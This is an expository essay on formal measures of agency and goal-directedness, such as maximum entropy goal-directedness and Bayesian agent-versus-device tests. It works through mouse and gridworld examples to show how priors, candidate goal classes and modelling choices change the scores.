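# How measures of agency depend on priors, variables and level of description

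## What an agency measure computes and what it must be told first

Agency is a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which things have it. A person does and a rock presumably doesn't, but a thermostat is a hard case. Over the past decade, several groups have tried to settle the dispute by calculation, using formulas that take a description of how a system behaves and return a number for how strongly it pursues a goal. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, because many of the feared harms involve systems that pursue goals, and developers could keep track of goal pursuit if they could measure it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that there is still no established method for attributing goals reliably.

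Each of these formulas needs inputs that behaviour alone doesn't supply. Somebody has to decide where the system ends, which of its movements count as actions, which goals to consider and what aimless behaviour would look like. These decisions are modelling choices, and a complete set of them is a frame. If a different frame can give a different answer about the same system, the number may mostly reflect the modeller's choices rather than the system.

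### The mouse and the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses an example small enough to work out by hand. A mouse sits in the middle of a row of cells. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and the mouse can tell which. The mouse moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't.

The mouse's policy gives the probability of each move in each situation, for instance "go toward the cheese with probability 0.8, wherever it is". A utility function represents a goal by assigning a number to every outcome, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A causal model is a set of variables, with an arrow from one to another if intervening on the first would change the second. The variables here are the cheese's position, the mouse's move, and whether the mouse eats. An arrow runs from the cheese's position to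 the mouse's move because shifting the cheese changes the move, whereas turning the mouse around by hand doesn't shift the cheese. A Markov decision process describes a series of moves. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, and receives a reward, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

### From the intentional stance to a formula

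The idea behind the measure comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. You can work from its physics. You can assume it will do what it was designed to do, as people do with an alarm clock they haven't opened. Or you can take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This works well in chess, where a player usually has many legal moves but only a few reasonable ones, so assuming that the opponent wants to win greatly reduces the moves to consider. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity really does have beliefs and desires.

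The intentional stance succeeds only when attributing a goal to something lets you predict its behaviour better than you could without the goal. Without this requirement, the stance would work on everything, a problem Dennett illustrates with the lectern in the lecture room. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett replies that the stance did not improve the prediction, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

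That reply nearly describes a measurement, because it calls for comparing two predictions. A measure must also specify exactly what behaviour to expect from a system with a given goal, including one that pursues it badly, and what to expect without assuming a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to compare goal-based descriptions with plain input-output ones. MacDermott and colleagues use a different method, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

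### How MEG works

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and it is highest when every option is equally likely. The principle of maximum entropy, due to the physicist Edwin Jaynes, tells a forecaster to choose the most spread-out distribution consistent with what they know, so that they assume nothing extra. MEG applies this to goals. Fix a utility function. For every average utility that some policy could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. This gives a family of policies, one for each level of competence, each pursuing the goal to that level and otherwise behaving as randomly as possible. Then pick the member of the family that best predicts the observed behaviour, and subtract what uniform guessing would have achieved. For a single decision with n options:

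MEG = max over q in the family of the average of [log q(move | situation) − log(1/n)]

The average runs over what the system actually does, and with several decisions the terms add up.

The mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time has an average utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Many policies reach 0.6, including one that always succeeds when the cheese is on the left and succeeds 60% of the time when it is on the right. The family includes the most random of these policies, which succeeds 80% of the time on both sides and happens to match the mouse exactly. The average log-probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for uniform guessing. The difference is 0.19 nats, a nat being the unit of information under natural logarithms (one bit is about 0.69 nats). A mouse that never misses is perfectly predictable given the goal, so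 its score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Average utility | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 0.69 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.69 |

In the top row, a mouse that always avoids cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it, because the family includes policies that do worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the score tracks how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. They also note that anyone who dislikes this can easily fix it by giving the score a minus sign whenever the policy does worse than random.

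They prove three properties of MEG. The first is that rescaling the utility function or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score. This matters because utilities have no natural unit: by the classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Levine (2026) restates in *Math for AI Safety*, a person's preferences fix a utility function only up to a positive multiplier and a constant. A cruder method, which plugs the utility function straight into a standard formula for noisy choice, lacks this property. It scores the flawless mouse as more goal-directed when cheese is worth 2 than when it is worth 1, with log-probabilities of −0.018 and −0.13 for the same behaviour. MEG avoids this because doubling the utilities doesn't change which policies are the most random at each level of competence.

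The score is never below zero, because uniform guessing always belongs to the family, and it never exceeds the sum of log n over all decisions. This upper bound grows with the length of the task, so MEG measures accumulated evidence rather than intensity. A mouse that succeeds in 80% of ten fresh cheese trials scores 1.9, well above a flawless mouse with one trial. A system reaches the upper bound only if it follows the single best (or single worst) policy for the goal, so easy goals tend to score lower. In MacDermott and colleagues' small gridworld with a cliff and a gusting wind, optimal policies scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 for goal regions of one, two, three and four squares. Despite the rise at four squares, scores generally fall as the goal gets easier, because doing well is weaker evidence of trying when many policies do well.

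Finally, a system scores zero toward anything it cannot affect. If every policy reaches the same average utility, the family contains only uniform guessing, so the difference that MEG measures is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise this case by removing the cheese from the mouse example. Every route is then equally good, and they are right that behaviour can't distinguish wandering from searching. But MEG gives both a zero, so it doesn't attribute a goal to the wandering mouse. The drawback, which they mention in a footnote, is that zero is also the highest score possible in this case, so a zero can mean either that the mouse ignored the cheese or that it never had a chance to show an interest in it.

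The same subtraction means that MEG gives a trivial kind of goal a score of zero. Under the definition in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), any variable counts as an agent if it is assigned a constant utility function, because any behaviour is then optimal. The paper notes that such a description makes no false predictions, but no informative ones either.

### What the calculation already assumed

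The arithmetic above is uncontroversial, but it required five choices before it could start. The following results come from changing those choices one at a time while the 80% mouse behaves exactly as before.

| Modelling choice | As first computed | An alternative | New score (was 0.19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get the cheese | End up in the left cell | 0 |
| Variables | The mouse's move depends on where the cheese is | Leave the cheese's position out | 0 |
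| Boundary | The mouse includes its nose | The nose is part of the surroundings, and causes every miss | 0.69 |
| Action list | Left, right | Left, right, stay put | 0.46 |
| Baseline | Moves left or right at random | Drifts to the cheese 70% of the time | 0.03 |

The boundary row is based on the assumption that the nose points the wrong way a fifth of the time and the rest of the mouse always follows it. If the nose is counted as outside the system, the rest of the mouse makes the best possible use of the signal it gets.

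Adding "stay put" to the list of actions matters even though the mouse never stays put, because the extra option makes uniform guessing worse and the same behaviour then counts as more surprising. If the lectern is described as having only one option, its score cannot rise above log 1, which is zero. If it is described as choosing between staying and leaving, with the goal of staying, it scores 0.69, as much as the flawless mouse. The fact that it stands still doesn't settle which description is right.

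Uniform guessing is a convenient baseline, but a mouse without goals might behave in other ways. Measures can also use more than distance from the baseline. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as the willingness to use the capabilities one has. Its score also starts from uniformly random action, but it divides the system's improvement over random by the improvement it could have made with full use of its abilities. If the 80% mouse has a nose that is right 80% of the time, it scores 0.6/0.6 = 1, fully goal-directed. If its nose is perfect, it scores 0.6/1 = 0.6. This measure therefore also needs an estimate of capability. For language models, Everitt and colleagues estimated capability by testing subtasks separately, such as judging the height of one block, and then simulating how tall a tower a model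 with those errors would build if it tried.

### Four different complaints

People who object that such numbers depend on the modeller may mean any of several different things.

The result of an agency measure is relative to a frame. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this holds for agency in general, because you can't say whether a system is an agent until you have fixed its boundary, the causal variables, a test for meaningful goal pursuit and a standard for what counts as adapting. The table above supports this for MEG. By itself, this is no worse than speed being relative to whatever you measure it against, and the remedy is to state the frame.

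A stronger complaint is that the choice of frame is arbitrary, meaning that no reason favours one frame over another. Abel and colleagues say this too, but their arguments mostly support the weaker claim that more than one frame is available. They also leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. Sometimes there is a good reason for the choice. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), the goal likewise comes from the observer, and another observer might attribute a different one. But in one of the paper's examples, a robot's designer specifies its goal, so the choice of that goal isn't arbitrary.

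Underdetermination is a separate problem that remains even after everyone has agreed on a frame. "Wants cheese", "wants this piece of cheese" and "wants to stave off hunger" all fit the flawless mouse's behaviour perfectly, and Rajcic and Søgaard ask how any behavioural measure could tell such goals apart. Replacing the cheese with another food would help distinguish some pairs of goals, but watching more of the same trials would not. The problem gets worse when the system's beliefs are also unknown because, as Levine points out, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a model of the world.

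The last complaint is instability, where a tiny change in the input produces a large change in the output. The one-move mouse's score is stable, since going from 80% to 81% moves it from 0.19 to 0.21. But MacDermott and colleagues warn that in longer tasks, two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores. For example, two mice might have policies that would act alike everywhere except at the first junction. One turns into a maze full of cheese and tracks it down piece by piece, while the other turns into an empty room and wanders. MEG counts only the situations that a policy actually reaches, so only the first mouse produces evidence of a goal.

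### Scores and verdicts

A change in the score doesn't always change the verdict. The score is the number the formula returns, and the verdict is the conclusion someone draws from it, such as "this is an agent" or "A is more goal-directed than B". Converting nats to bits turns 0.69 into 1 and 0.19 into 0.28, but no sensible verdict changes. Adding the stay-put option raises the flawless mouse from 0.69 to 1.10 and the 80% mouse from 0.19 to 0.46. The flawless mouse still scores higher, so the comparison between them is unchanged. But if anything scoring above 0.3 counts as an agent, the 80% mouse now counts as one too.

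Changing the baseline can also reverse rankings. Under uniform guessing, the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that goes half the time scores 0. Under the baseline that drifts to the cheese 70% of the time, they score 0.03 and 0.09. The mouse that moves at random now ranks as more goal-directed because it departs further from the baseline, even though it does so by going to the cheese less often. If doing worse than the baseline makes a score negative, this mouse scores −0.09 and the original order returns. The reversal therefore requires both the new baseline and an unsigned score.

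## The prior over goals

The mouse's score was easy to compute because someone had already decided that its goal was cheese. Usually nobody knows the goal beforehand, so a measure has to cover several candidates. Bayesian measures assign a weight to each candidate, and to the possibility that the system has no goal, before any behaviour is observed. These weights are the prior. Two people who start from different weights can watch the same behaviour and reach opposite verdicts. This matters more when a small difference in weights is enough to change the verdict.

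### Agents against devices

The test that Orseau and colleagues propose compares two kinds of description. A device turns what it senses directly into an action by some fixed rule, while an agent picks whichever action best serves its goal. Each kind enters the test as a mixture, meaning a weighted average over many candidates, and each mixture gets half of the prior. If M_agent and M_device are the probabilities that the two mixtures assign to the observed actions, Bayes' rule gives

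P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

The experiments take place in a gridworld, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon is a candidate goal with a quarter of the agents' weight. An agent makes a best move toward its balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The calculation averages over every ε from 0 to 1, so it doesn't assume that agents are competent.

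A device responds only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, which makes 24 possible situations and more than 10^14 possible rules. The device mixture averages over noisy versions of all these rules. If a situation has come up k times and the triangle made the same move each time, the mixture gives that move a probability of (k + 1)/(k + 4) the next time. The probability starts at a quarter and rises quickly, so repetitive behaviour soon favours the device explanation.

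The results are negative log-likelihoods, which are minus the natural logarithm of M_device or M_agent. Lower is better, and a difference of one nat means the likelihoods differ by a factor of e, about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent | Verdict from an even prior | Break-even prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device | 3 × 10^8 to 1 for agents |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent | 940 to 1 for devices |
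| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 for devices |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device | 12 to 1 for agents |

The last column is calculated from the published figures; Orseau and colleagues don't report it. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by e raised to the gap between the two log-likelihoods. For the circling path the gap is 19.47, which gives a factor of about 300 million. To conclude that the circling triangle is an agent, you would have to start out 300 million times as confident in agents as in devices. Hardly anyone has a prior that extreme, so assuming an even split doesn't affect the conclusion for that path. But a biologist watching a live animal might well start at more than 12 to 1 for agents, which would reverse the conclusion for the random path.

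Both mixtures also predict the random path worse than chance, which no prior can fix. Guessing uniformly among four moves for 100 steps gives 100 × log 4 = 138.6, which is better than either mixture. The 92% probability of a device only means that the device mixture predicts the path less badly. Orseau and colleagues assume that one of the two mixtures explains any path, so the test can't return "neither".

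### A path that changes target

On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to a different one. The device mixture scores 64.49. If every agent keeps a single goal, the agent mixture scores 92.14, and the odds favour the device by about 10^12 to 1. Orseau and colleagues then let agents change goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) of switching at step t. The agent mixture now scores 30.30 for the same path, and the odds favour the agent by about 7 × 10^14 to 1.

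The second prior is reasonable, since people often change their minds partway through a route. On a path where no switch is needed, allowing for one lowers the path's log probability by at most log(t + 1), or 4.6 nats after 100 steps. But the paper uses the switching prior only on this path, and it doesn't also allow the devices to change rules midway.

Only a prior that practically rules out a change of goal gives the device verdict here, so the reversal doesn't prove that priors can produce any verdict. The fixed-goal prior gives a change of goal no weight at all. If switching agents instead get even one trillionth of the agents' weight, the agent mixture scores at worst 30.30 + log(10^12) = 57.9, which still beats the device.

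Moving weight among hypotheses that already have some has much less effect. With four equally weighted goals, no reweighting can raise the agent mixture's score by more than log 4 = 1.39 nats, because the best goal already has a quarter of the weight. That is too little to overturn the 2.47-nat gap on the random path. Reweighting can lower the score by much more. On the straight path, the device would score higher than the agent mixture if the prior gave the right balloon a probability below about 1 in 3,800, assuming the other three goals explain almost none of the path. Adding goals, such as avoiding walls, can also change the result.

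Orseau and colleagues also suggest changing the goal weights by hand in one situation. A common way to favour simple hypotheses is to give one that takes ℓ bits to write down a weight of 2^−ℓ. A speed prior also penalises hypotheses that take a long time to compute. If devices have a speed prior, a device that plans its route is penalised for the planning time, while the agent mixture is not. Everything may then look like an agent, so they suggest weighting goals by 2^−2ℓ. For a goal that takes ten bits to describe, this lowers the agent mixture's score by 6.93 nats, slightly more than its entire margin on the straight path. They suggest the change because too many things would count as agents under the original weights, so the prior is partly set by an existing opinion about what counts as an agent.

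### When evidence outweighs the prior

A prior shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, while evidence accumulates. Each trial with the 80% mouse provides, on average, 0.19 nats of evidence against the hypothesis that it moves at random. An observer who starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of random movement needs 6.9 nats to reach even odds, which takes about 36 trials. Starting from a million to one takes about 72. Large disagreements can therefore disappear fairly quickly, provided that everyone gives the true hypothesis some weight and the competing hypotheses keep predicting different behaviour. If two goals fit every trial equally well, as cheese and relief from hunger do, the odds between them don't change from the prior odds.

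The same can happen when we ask whether something is an agent or a device. The gridworld devices can't plan, because a rule with 24 entries is too small to hold a route. But Orseau and colleagues describe an ideal version of the test in which the devices include every computable rule, with a weight of 2^−ℓ for a rule of length ℓ. Some of these rules compute what an agent would do and output the same actions. If the interpreter needed for this takes c bits, the device mixture always gives the observed actions at least 2^−c times the probability that the agents give them. Starting from an even prior, the odds for an agent can then never exceed 2^c to 1, however many actions are observed.

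The number c depends on the programming language. Theorists describe this as a choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. For some purposes the choice hardly matters. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data, written K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. By the invariance theorem, if a 500-bit compiler lets machine B run programs written for machine A, then no data can take more than 500 bits longer to describe on B than on A.

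Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, apply the theorem to Solomonoff induction, which predicts data by weighting every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. The number of mistakes it makes when predicting a computable string of zeros and ones is at most a multiple of the string's Kolmogorov complexity, so changing the machine changes this limit only by a constant. They show that no similar guarantee holds for a well-known measure of intelligence.

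### Heaven and hell

Legg-Hutter intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, is a policy's average performance over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = sum over environments ν of w(ν) × V(π, ν)

Here V(π, ν) is the expected reward of policy π in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and w(ν) is the environment's weight, typically 2^−K(ν). Because the reward is part of the environment, w is a prior over goals as well as over worlds. AIXI, an ideal, uncomputable policy, gets the highest possible score by definition if the score uses the same weights as AIXI. Leike and Hutter prove that other legitimate weights can bring its score close to zero.

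1. Take the AIXI policy for any allowed weights w, and call its first action a.
2. Construct an environment where taking action a first leads to reward 0 forever (hell), and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever (heaven). A short program can simulate this environment, because it only has to check one action. The environment is therefore computable and already on the list.
3. Choose a small number ε. Multiply all the old weights by ε, then add 1 − ε to the weight of the new environment. Every computable environment still has a positive weight and the weights still add up to at most 1, so this is a legitimate universal prior.
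4. AIXI takes action a first and goes to hell in the new environment. The old weights can contribute at most ε, so its score is at most ε.
5. A policy that starts with any other action goes to heaven, so its score is at least 1 − ε.

With ε = 0.001, AIXI scores below 0.001, while a policy that starts with a different action and does nothing useful afterwards scores above 0.999. No policy scores in between, so the score depends almost entirely on the first action. Leike and Hutter also prove that every computable policy, including one that always does nothing, scores within ε of the top score under some universal prior.

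Prediction avoids this problem because the data arrive whatever the forecaster guesses, and hypotheses that get the data wrong lose weight. The weights in Legg-Hutter intelligence are more like the marks assigned to exam questions, in that no observation corrects them. An agent that acts on a bad prior may also never correct it. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior, which puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from some chosen policy, and then gives zero reward forever. As long as the agent expects a reasonable reward from the chosen policy, it never departs from it and so never learns that the punishment would not have come.

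### The search for a natural machine

One could object that nobody would use such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and they hope the examples will help others look for natural ones. For example, the machine that makes every policy equally good for the first m steps has no programs of m bits or fewer.

Turning this reply into a rule is harder. One possible rule would require a short compiler in each direction between a proposed machine and some trusted reference machine. The rule would have to be very strict to exclude the rigged machine in the heaven-and-hell example. With ε = 0.001, that machine needs only about ten extra bits to run programs for the original one, because reducing a weight a thousandfold is equivalent to adding ten bits. Somebody would also still have to choose the reference machine.

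In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to do without a reference machine. The idea was to let universal computers keep emulating one another at random, and to weight each computer by its long-run share of the time. Unnatural computers should be hard to emulate, so they should come up rarely and get little weight. Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists over all computers. Müller thinks the reason for this failure suggests that every other attempt to completely remove the dependence on the reference machine must also fail, though restricting the class of computers might remove some of it.

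A symmetric prior, which gives every environment the same weight as a copy with its rewards flipped, partly fixes this problem. Leike and Hutter mention it as a natural way to give random behaviour a score of ½. It would neutralise the example above, because an environment where action a leads to hell would have the same weight as one where it leads to heaven. But the first reward can still reveal which version of an environment the agent is in, and one policy's reactions to it can then earn more across the two versions than another's.

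I think it's fair to call ε = 0.001 unnatural, but that objection doesn't help us choose between two ordinary languages. If a goal takes 100 more bits to describe in one language than in the other, its weight differs by a factor of about 10^30.

### Charging for the goal and the beliefs

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, proposes a measure that counts the cost of describing the machine as well as the goal:

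g(π) = max over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)]

U is a utility function and M is a universal machine that supplies the agent's prior beliefs. The minimum runs over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π at achieving U, judged by those beliefs. The formula takes the length of the shortest program for any such policy and subtracts the length of the description of the agent's goal and beliefs. If the goal and beliefs take 2,000 bits to describe and no program under 10,000 bits does as well as π, the score is at least 8,000.

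A contrived goal such as "do exactly what this system does" does not raise the score under this formula. It takes about as many bits to state as the system's own policy, so the difference is roughly zero. The heaven-and-hell prior does not raise the score either, since a trivial program can choose the right first action and describing the rigged machine still takes bits. Because the formula searches over machines instead of using one the modeller picked, changing the language used to measure lengths changes the score only by a constant. Kosoy notes that this stops being true if the modeller fixes the beliefs in advance, because the score then depends on the machine that supplies them.

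A constant of a few hundred bits hardly matters to a score of 8,000, but it can be much larger than a thermostat's score. Kosoy expects the inferred goal to be stable only for highly agentic systems, and sees no canonical way to assign a utility function to a rock. So the invariance helps least with simple systems, including the thermostat, the example that motivated having a measure.

In the comments on Kosoy's proposal, a reader also argued that some very agentic programs would score low. In chess, for example, a program with unlimited time can play perfectly by searching every possible continuation, and it needs only a few lines of code beyond the rules. The shortest program that plays as well as a strong chess engine is therefore very short, so the engine gets almost no credit for pursuing a win. Kosoy accepted the point and regards this version as a toy model, to be replaced by one that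 also counts computing time. Someone would then have to decide how many bits each second of computing should count for, much as with the speed prior.

### Uniform over what?

Counting goals might seem to avoid these decisions about simplicity. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare how often a policy turns up when goals are random with how often it turns up when policies are random:

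G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random policies)

A random policy takes a random action in each state. A random-reward policy is optimal or nearly optimal for rewards drawn at random between −1 and 1, one for every transition from one state to another. A sparse version assigns rewards to only some transitions, using sparsity as a stand-in for simple goals. Two more ratios have the sparse version in the numerator and one of the other two in the denominator.

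Nobody can list every reward function, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier trained on equal numbers of policies from the two sources. If the classifier gives a policy probability p of having come from rewards, the ratio is G = p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means a ratio of 4.

The word "uniform" is ambiguous here. Suppose a mouse comes to a fork. Turning left takes it to cell A, where the trip ends. Turning right takes it to a junction, where it chooses between cells B and C. A policy specifies a turn at the fork and a choice at the junction, so there are four policies, each with a probability of a quarter under random policies. The ratio depends on which quantities get the uniform random numbers.

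| What gets an independent uniform number | Chance that turning right is optimal | G of a right-turning policy | G of a left-turning policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three end cells | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Each of the four moves, with rewards adding up | 0.64 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| The value of cell A and the value of the junction | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, each cell is best a third of the time, and two of the three are on the right. In the last row, the junction as a whole is no more likely to be good than cell A. The rows differ because uniform numbers don't stay uniform when you combine them. For example, the better of two uniform numbers falls in the upper half of the range three quarters of the time. Xu and Rivera suggest, as an intermediate baseline, a variant that draws the values of states first and then finds rewards to match.

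Cubing the rewards of the end cells doesn't change the first row, because the best cell is still the best. Splitting a cell or duplicating an action would change that row.

The ratio also doesn't measure how devoted an agent is to its goal. A mouse that wants what is in cell A and goes there every time gets a ratio of 0.67 in the first row, only because fewer possible goals lead that way. Xu and Rivera found that the ratio's usefulness also depends on the environment. In environments where every state had an action for staying put, policies derived from rewards could be distinguished from random ones because they stayed put less and reached states with more exits. In environments with randomly drawn transition probabilities, policies derived from rewards looked much like random ones, because 10,000 random reward functions produced almost as many different optimal policies and the most common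 appeared only one to three times.

### Results that hold across many priors

If no single prior is clearly right, an analyst can use every prior that seems reasonable and report the lowest and highest results. Statisticians call this robust Bayesian analysis. For the gridworld, suppose that reasonable priors give agents a probability between 10% and 90%, and give each of the four goals at least 5% of the agents' weight. Each goal's weight then lies between 0.2 and 3.4 times its original value of one quarter, so M_agent stays within the same factors of its original value, which is enough to bound the results.

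| Path | Probability of an agent across these priors |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles | At most about 1 in 9 million |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 95% to 99.997% |
| Moves at random | 0.2% to 72% |

The first two verdicts hold under every prior in the set, but the verdict on the random path depends on the prior. Reporting only a single figure of 92% for devices would have hidden that dependence. The analyst still has to choose which priors to include. A set with both the fixed-goal prior and the switching prior gives a range from almost 0 to almost 1 for the path that changes target.

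Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose work on optimal policies Xu and Rivera build on, instead prove results that hold for most permutations of any reward distribution, where a permutation reassigns the same rewards to different outcomes. In the fork, for example, suppose the rewards of cells A, B and C follow any distribution without ties, and p, q and r are the probabilities that A, B and C, respectively, have the highest reward. There are six ways to reassign the rewards, and each of p, q and r ends up on cell A in two of them. Turning left is more likely to be optimal than turning right only if the probability on A is above ½. Since p, q and r add up to 1, at most one of them can be above ½. So in at least four of the six permutations, turning right is at least as likely to be optimal as turning left.

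The argument doesn't assume uniform rewards, and it covers all three rows of the table above. Turner and colleagues prove more general versions, in which most permutations favour an action that keeps more options open. These results describe a tendency across goals and don't give a score for any particular system. Counting permutations also treats them as equally relevant, which they may not be. If a trainer has taught the mouse to go to cell A, the mouse has one of the exceptional goals, however many other goals would have sent it right.

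## The set of goals a measure may consider

Before goals can be weighted, someone has to choose the candidate class, which is the set of utility functions that a measure may use to explain behaviour. Orseau and colleagues used four balloons as the candidate goals, but they could have used every square of the grid or every possible sequence of moves. The measure can miss a goal that the system really has if the class is too small, and it can attribute a goal to any system if the class is large enough.

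### When everything has a goal

A constant utility function makes every policy optimal, though MEG gives it a score of zero. Amin and Singh (2016) note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no series of experiments can rule out a constant utility function, because an agent with nothing to gain may do anything, including behave exactly like an agent that wants cheese.

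Utility functions that depend on the system's own actions cause more trouble. For any deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same situation, we can define a utility function that is 1 whenever the system takes that action and 0 otherwise. Only this policy achieves the maximum utility, so MEG gives it the maximum score, log n for each decision among n actions. A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese and 0.69 (log 2) for the goal of turning left. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

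The same construction works for behaviour that is partly random. If the utility of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the system takes it, the most random policy with the same average utility is the system's own policy, so the goal predicts the system as well as possible. When such goals are allowed, MEG only measures how predictable a system is. A mouse that turns left 80% of the time, regardless of where the cheese is, gets 0.19, the same as a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time.

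This triviality problem, where everything counts as having a goal, is different from underdetermination. Learning that the flawless mouse wants either cheese or relief from hunger is still informative, because a mouse that moves at random fits neither goal. If the class contains only the constant utility function, there is no doubt about which goal to attribute, but every system has that goal.

### Searching a class and averaging over it

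When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues use the highest score that any utility function in the class can produce:

MEG(class) = max over U in the class of MEG(U)

Suppose the class contains every utility function that depends only on whether the mouse eats. Since rescaling doesn't matter, only three cases are distinct: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese, and being indifferent. The 80% mouse scores 0.19, 0.19 and 0 on these, so its score for the class is 0.19. The two preferences score the same because the score is unsigned.

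If a measure takes the maximum over a set of utility functions, adding more functions can never lower the score. A Bayesian measure averages over the functions, so each new one takes some weight from the others and can lower the score.

For example, suppose a mouse chooses between left and right by coin flip, and we have a record of ten moves. Let the class contain 1,024 utility functions, one for each possible sequence of ten moves, so that an agent with one of these goals would follow its sequence exactly. One of them fits the record perfectly, so the maximum is 10 log 2 = 6.93 nats. The Bayesian average gives the record a probability of 1/1,024, the same as random guessing, so the evidence for a goal is zero. If we knew the mouse's true policy instead of one short record, MEG would also be zero for every class, because no goal can predict fair coin flips better than random guessing does.

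The path that goes straight to a balloon shows how a long list of goals can worsen the agent mixture's score. With the four equally weighted goals of Orseau and colleagues, the device mixture scored 18.16 and the agent mixture 11.31. If we weight N goals equally and assume that only the right balloon explains any of the path, the agent mixture scores 9.92 + log N, where 9.92 = 11.31 − log 4 is the score for that goal alone.

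| Number of goals | Agent mixture | Verdict from an even prior |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.31 | Agent, 940 to 1 |
| 100 | 14.53 | Agent, 38 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 16.83 | Agent, 3.8 to 1 |
| 3,800 | 18.17 | About even |
| 10,000 | 19.13 | Device, 2.6 to 1 |

The break-even point of roughly 3,800 goals matches the 1-in-3,800 weight found earlier for the right balloon. In practice the break-even point would be higher, because some added goals, such as reaching the square next to the balloon, would explain much of the same path. The list of goals can even be infinite if simpler goals get more weight. If a goal that takes ℓ bits to describe gets weight 2^−ℓ, the verdict is still "agent" as long as the right balloon takes no more than 11 bits to describe.

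Adding a goal can also help the agent mixture. On a path where the triangle turns whenever it meets a wall, the device mixture had a negative log-likelihood of 20.09 and the agent mixture 45.55. Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but that goal was not on the list. Adding it as a fifth goal with equal weight would reverse the verdict if its own negative log-likelihood were below 20.09 − log 5 = 18.48. On any other path, the addition would raise the agent mixture's negative log-likelihood by at most log(5/4) = 0.22 nats. Adding thousands of irrelevant goals would raise it much more.

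### A cliff, a wind and a wider target

MacDermott and colleagues tested the effect of searching a class of utility functions in CliffWorld, the windy gridworld mentioned earlier, which is four squares high and ten wide. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping onto the cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind carries it one square further up than intended. The reward is +10 for the goal square, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square. They widened the goal region from one square to four, along the top row and the back column, and computed an optimal policy for each version. The class they searched contained the utility functions over squares that a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units can represent.

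| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the true reward | Highest MEG found in the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Unlike the score for the true reward, the score for the class stays high as the task gets easier. This is because the optimal policy keeps heading for the nearest goal squares, even when others would do, and a narrower goal of reaching just those squares predicts its route better than the true reward does. The class score is therefore high partly because the measure attributes to the agent a goal it was not given. The two-square policy also scores higher than the four-square policy on the true reward but lower on the class, so the choice of class can change how policies rank.

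The class figures are averages over several runs of a search that can get stuck before finding the best utility function, so they are only lower bounds on the true maximum. This is why the larger class can show a lower figure in the top row (34.3 against 37.8), even though enlarging a class can't lower the true maximum.

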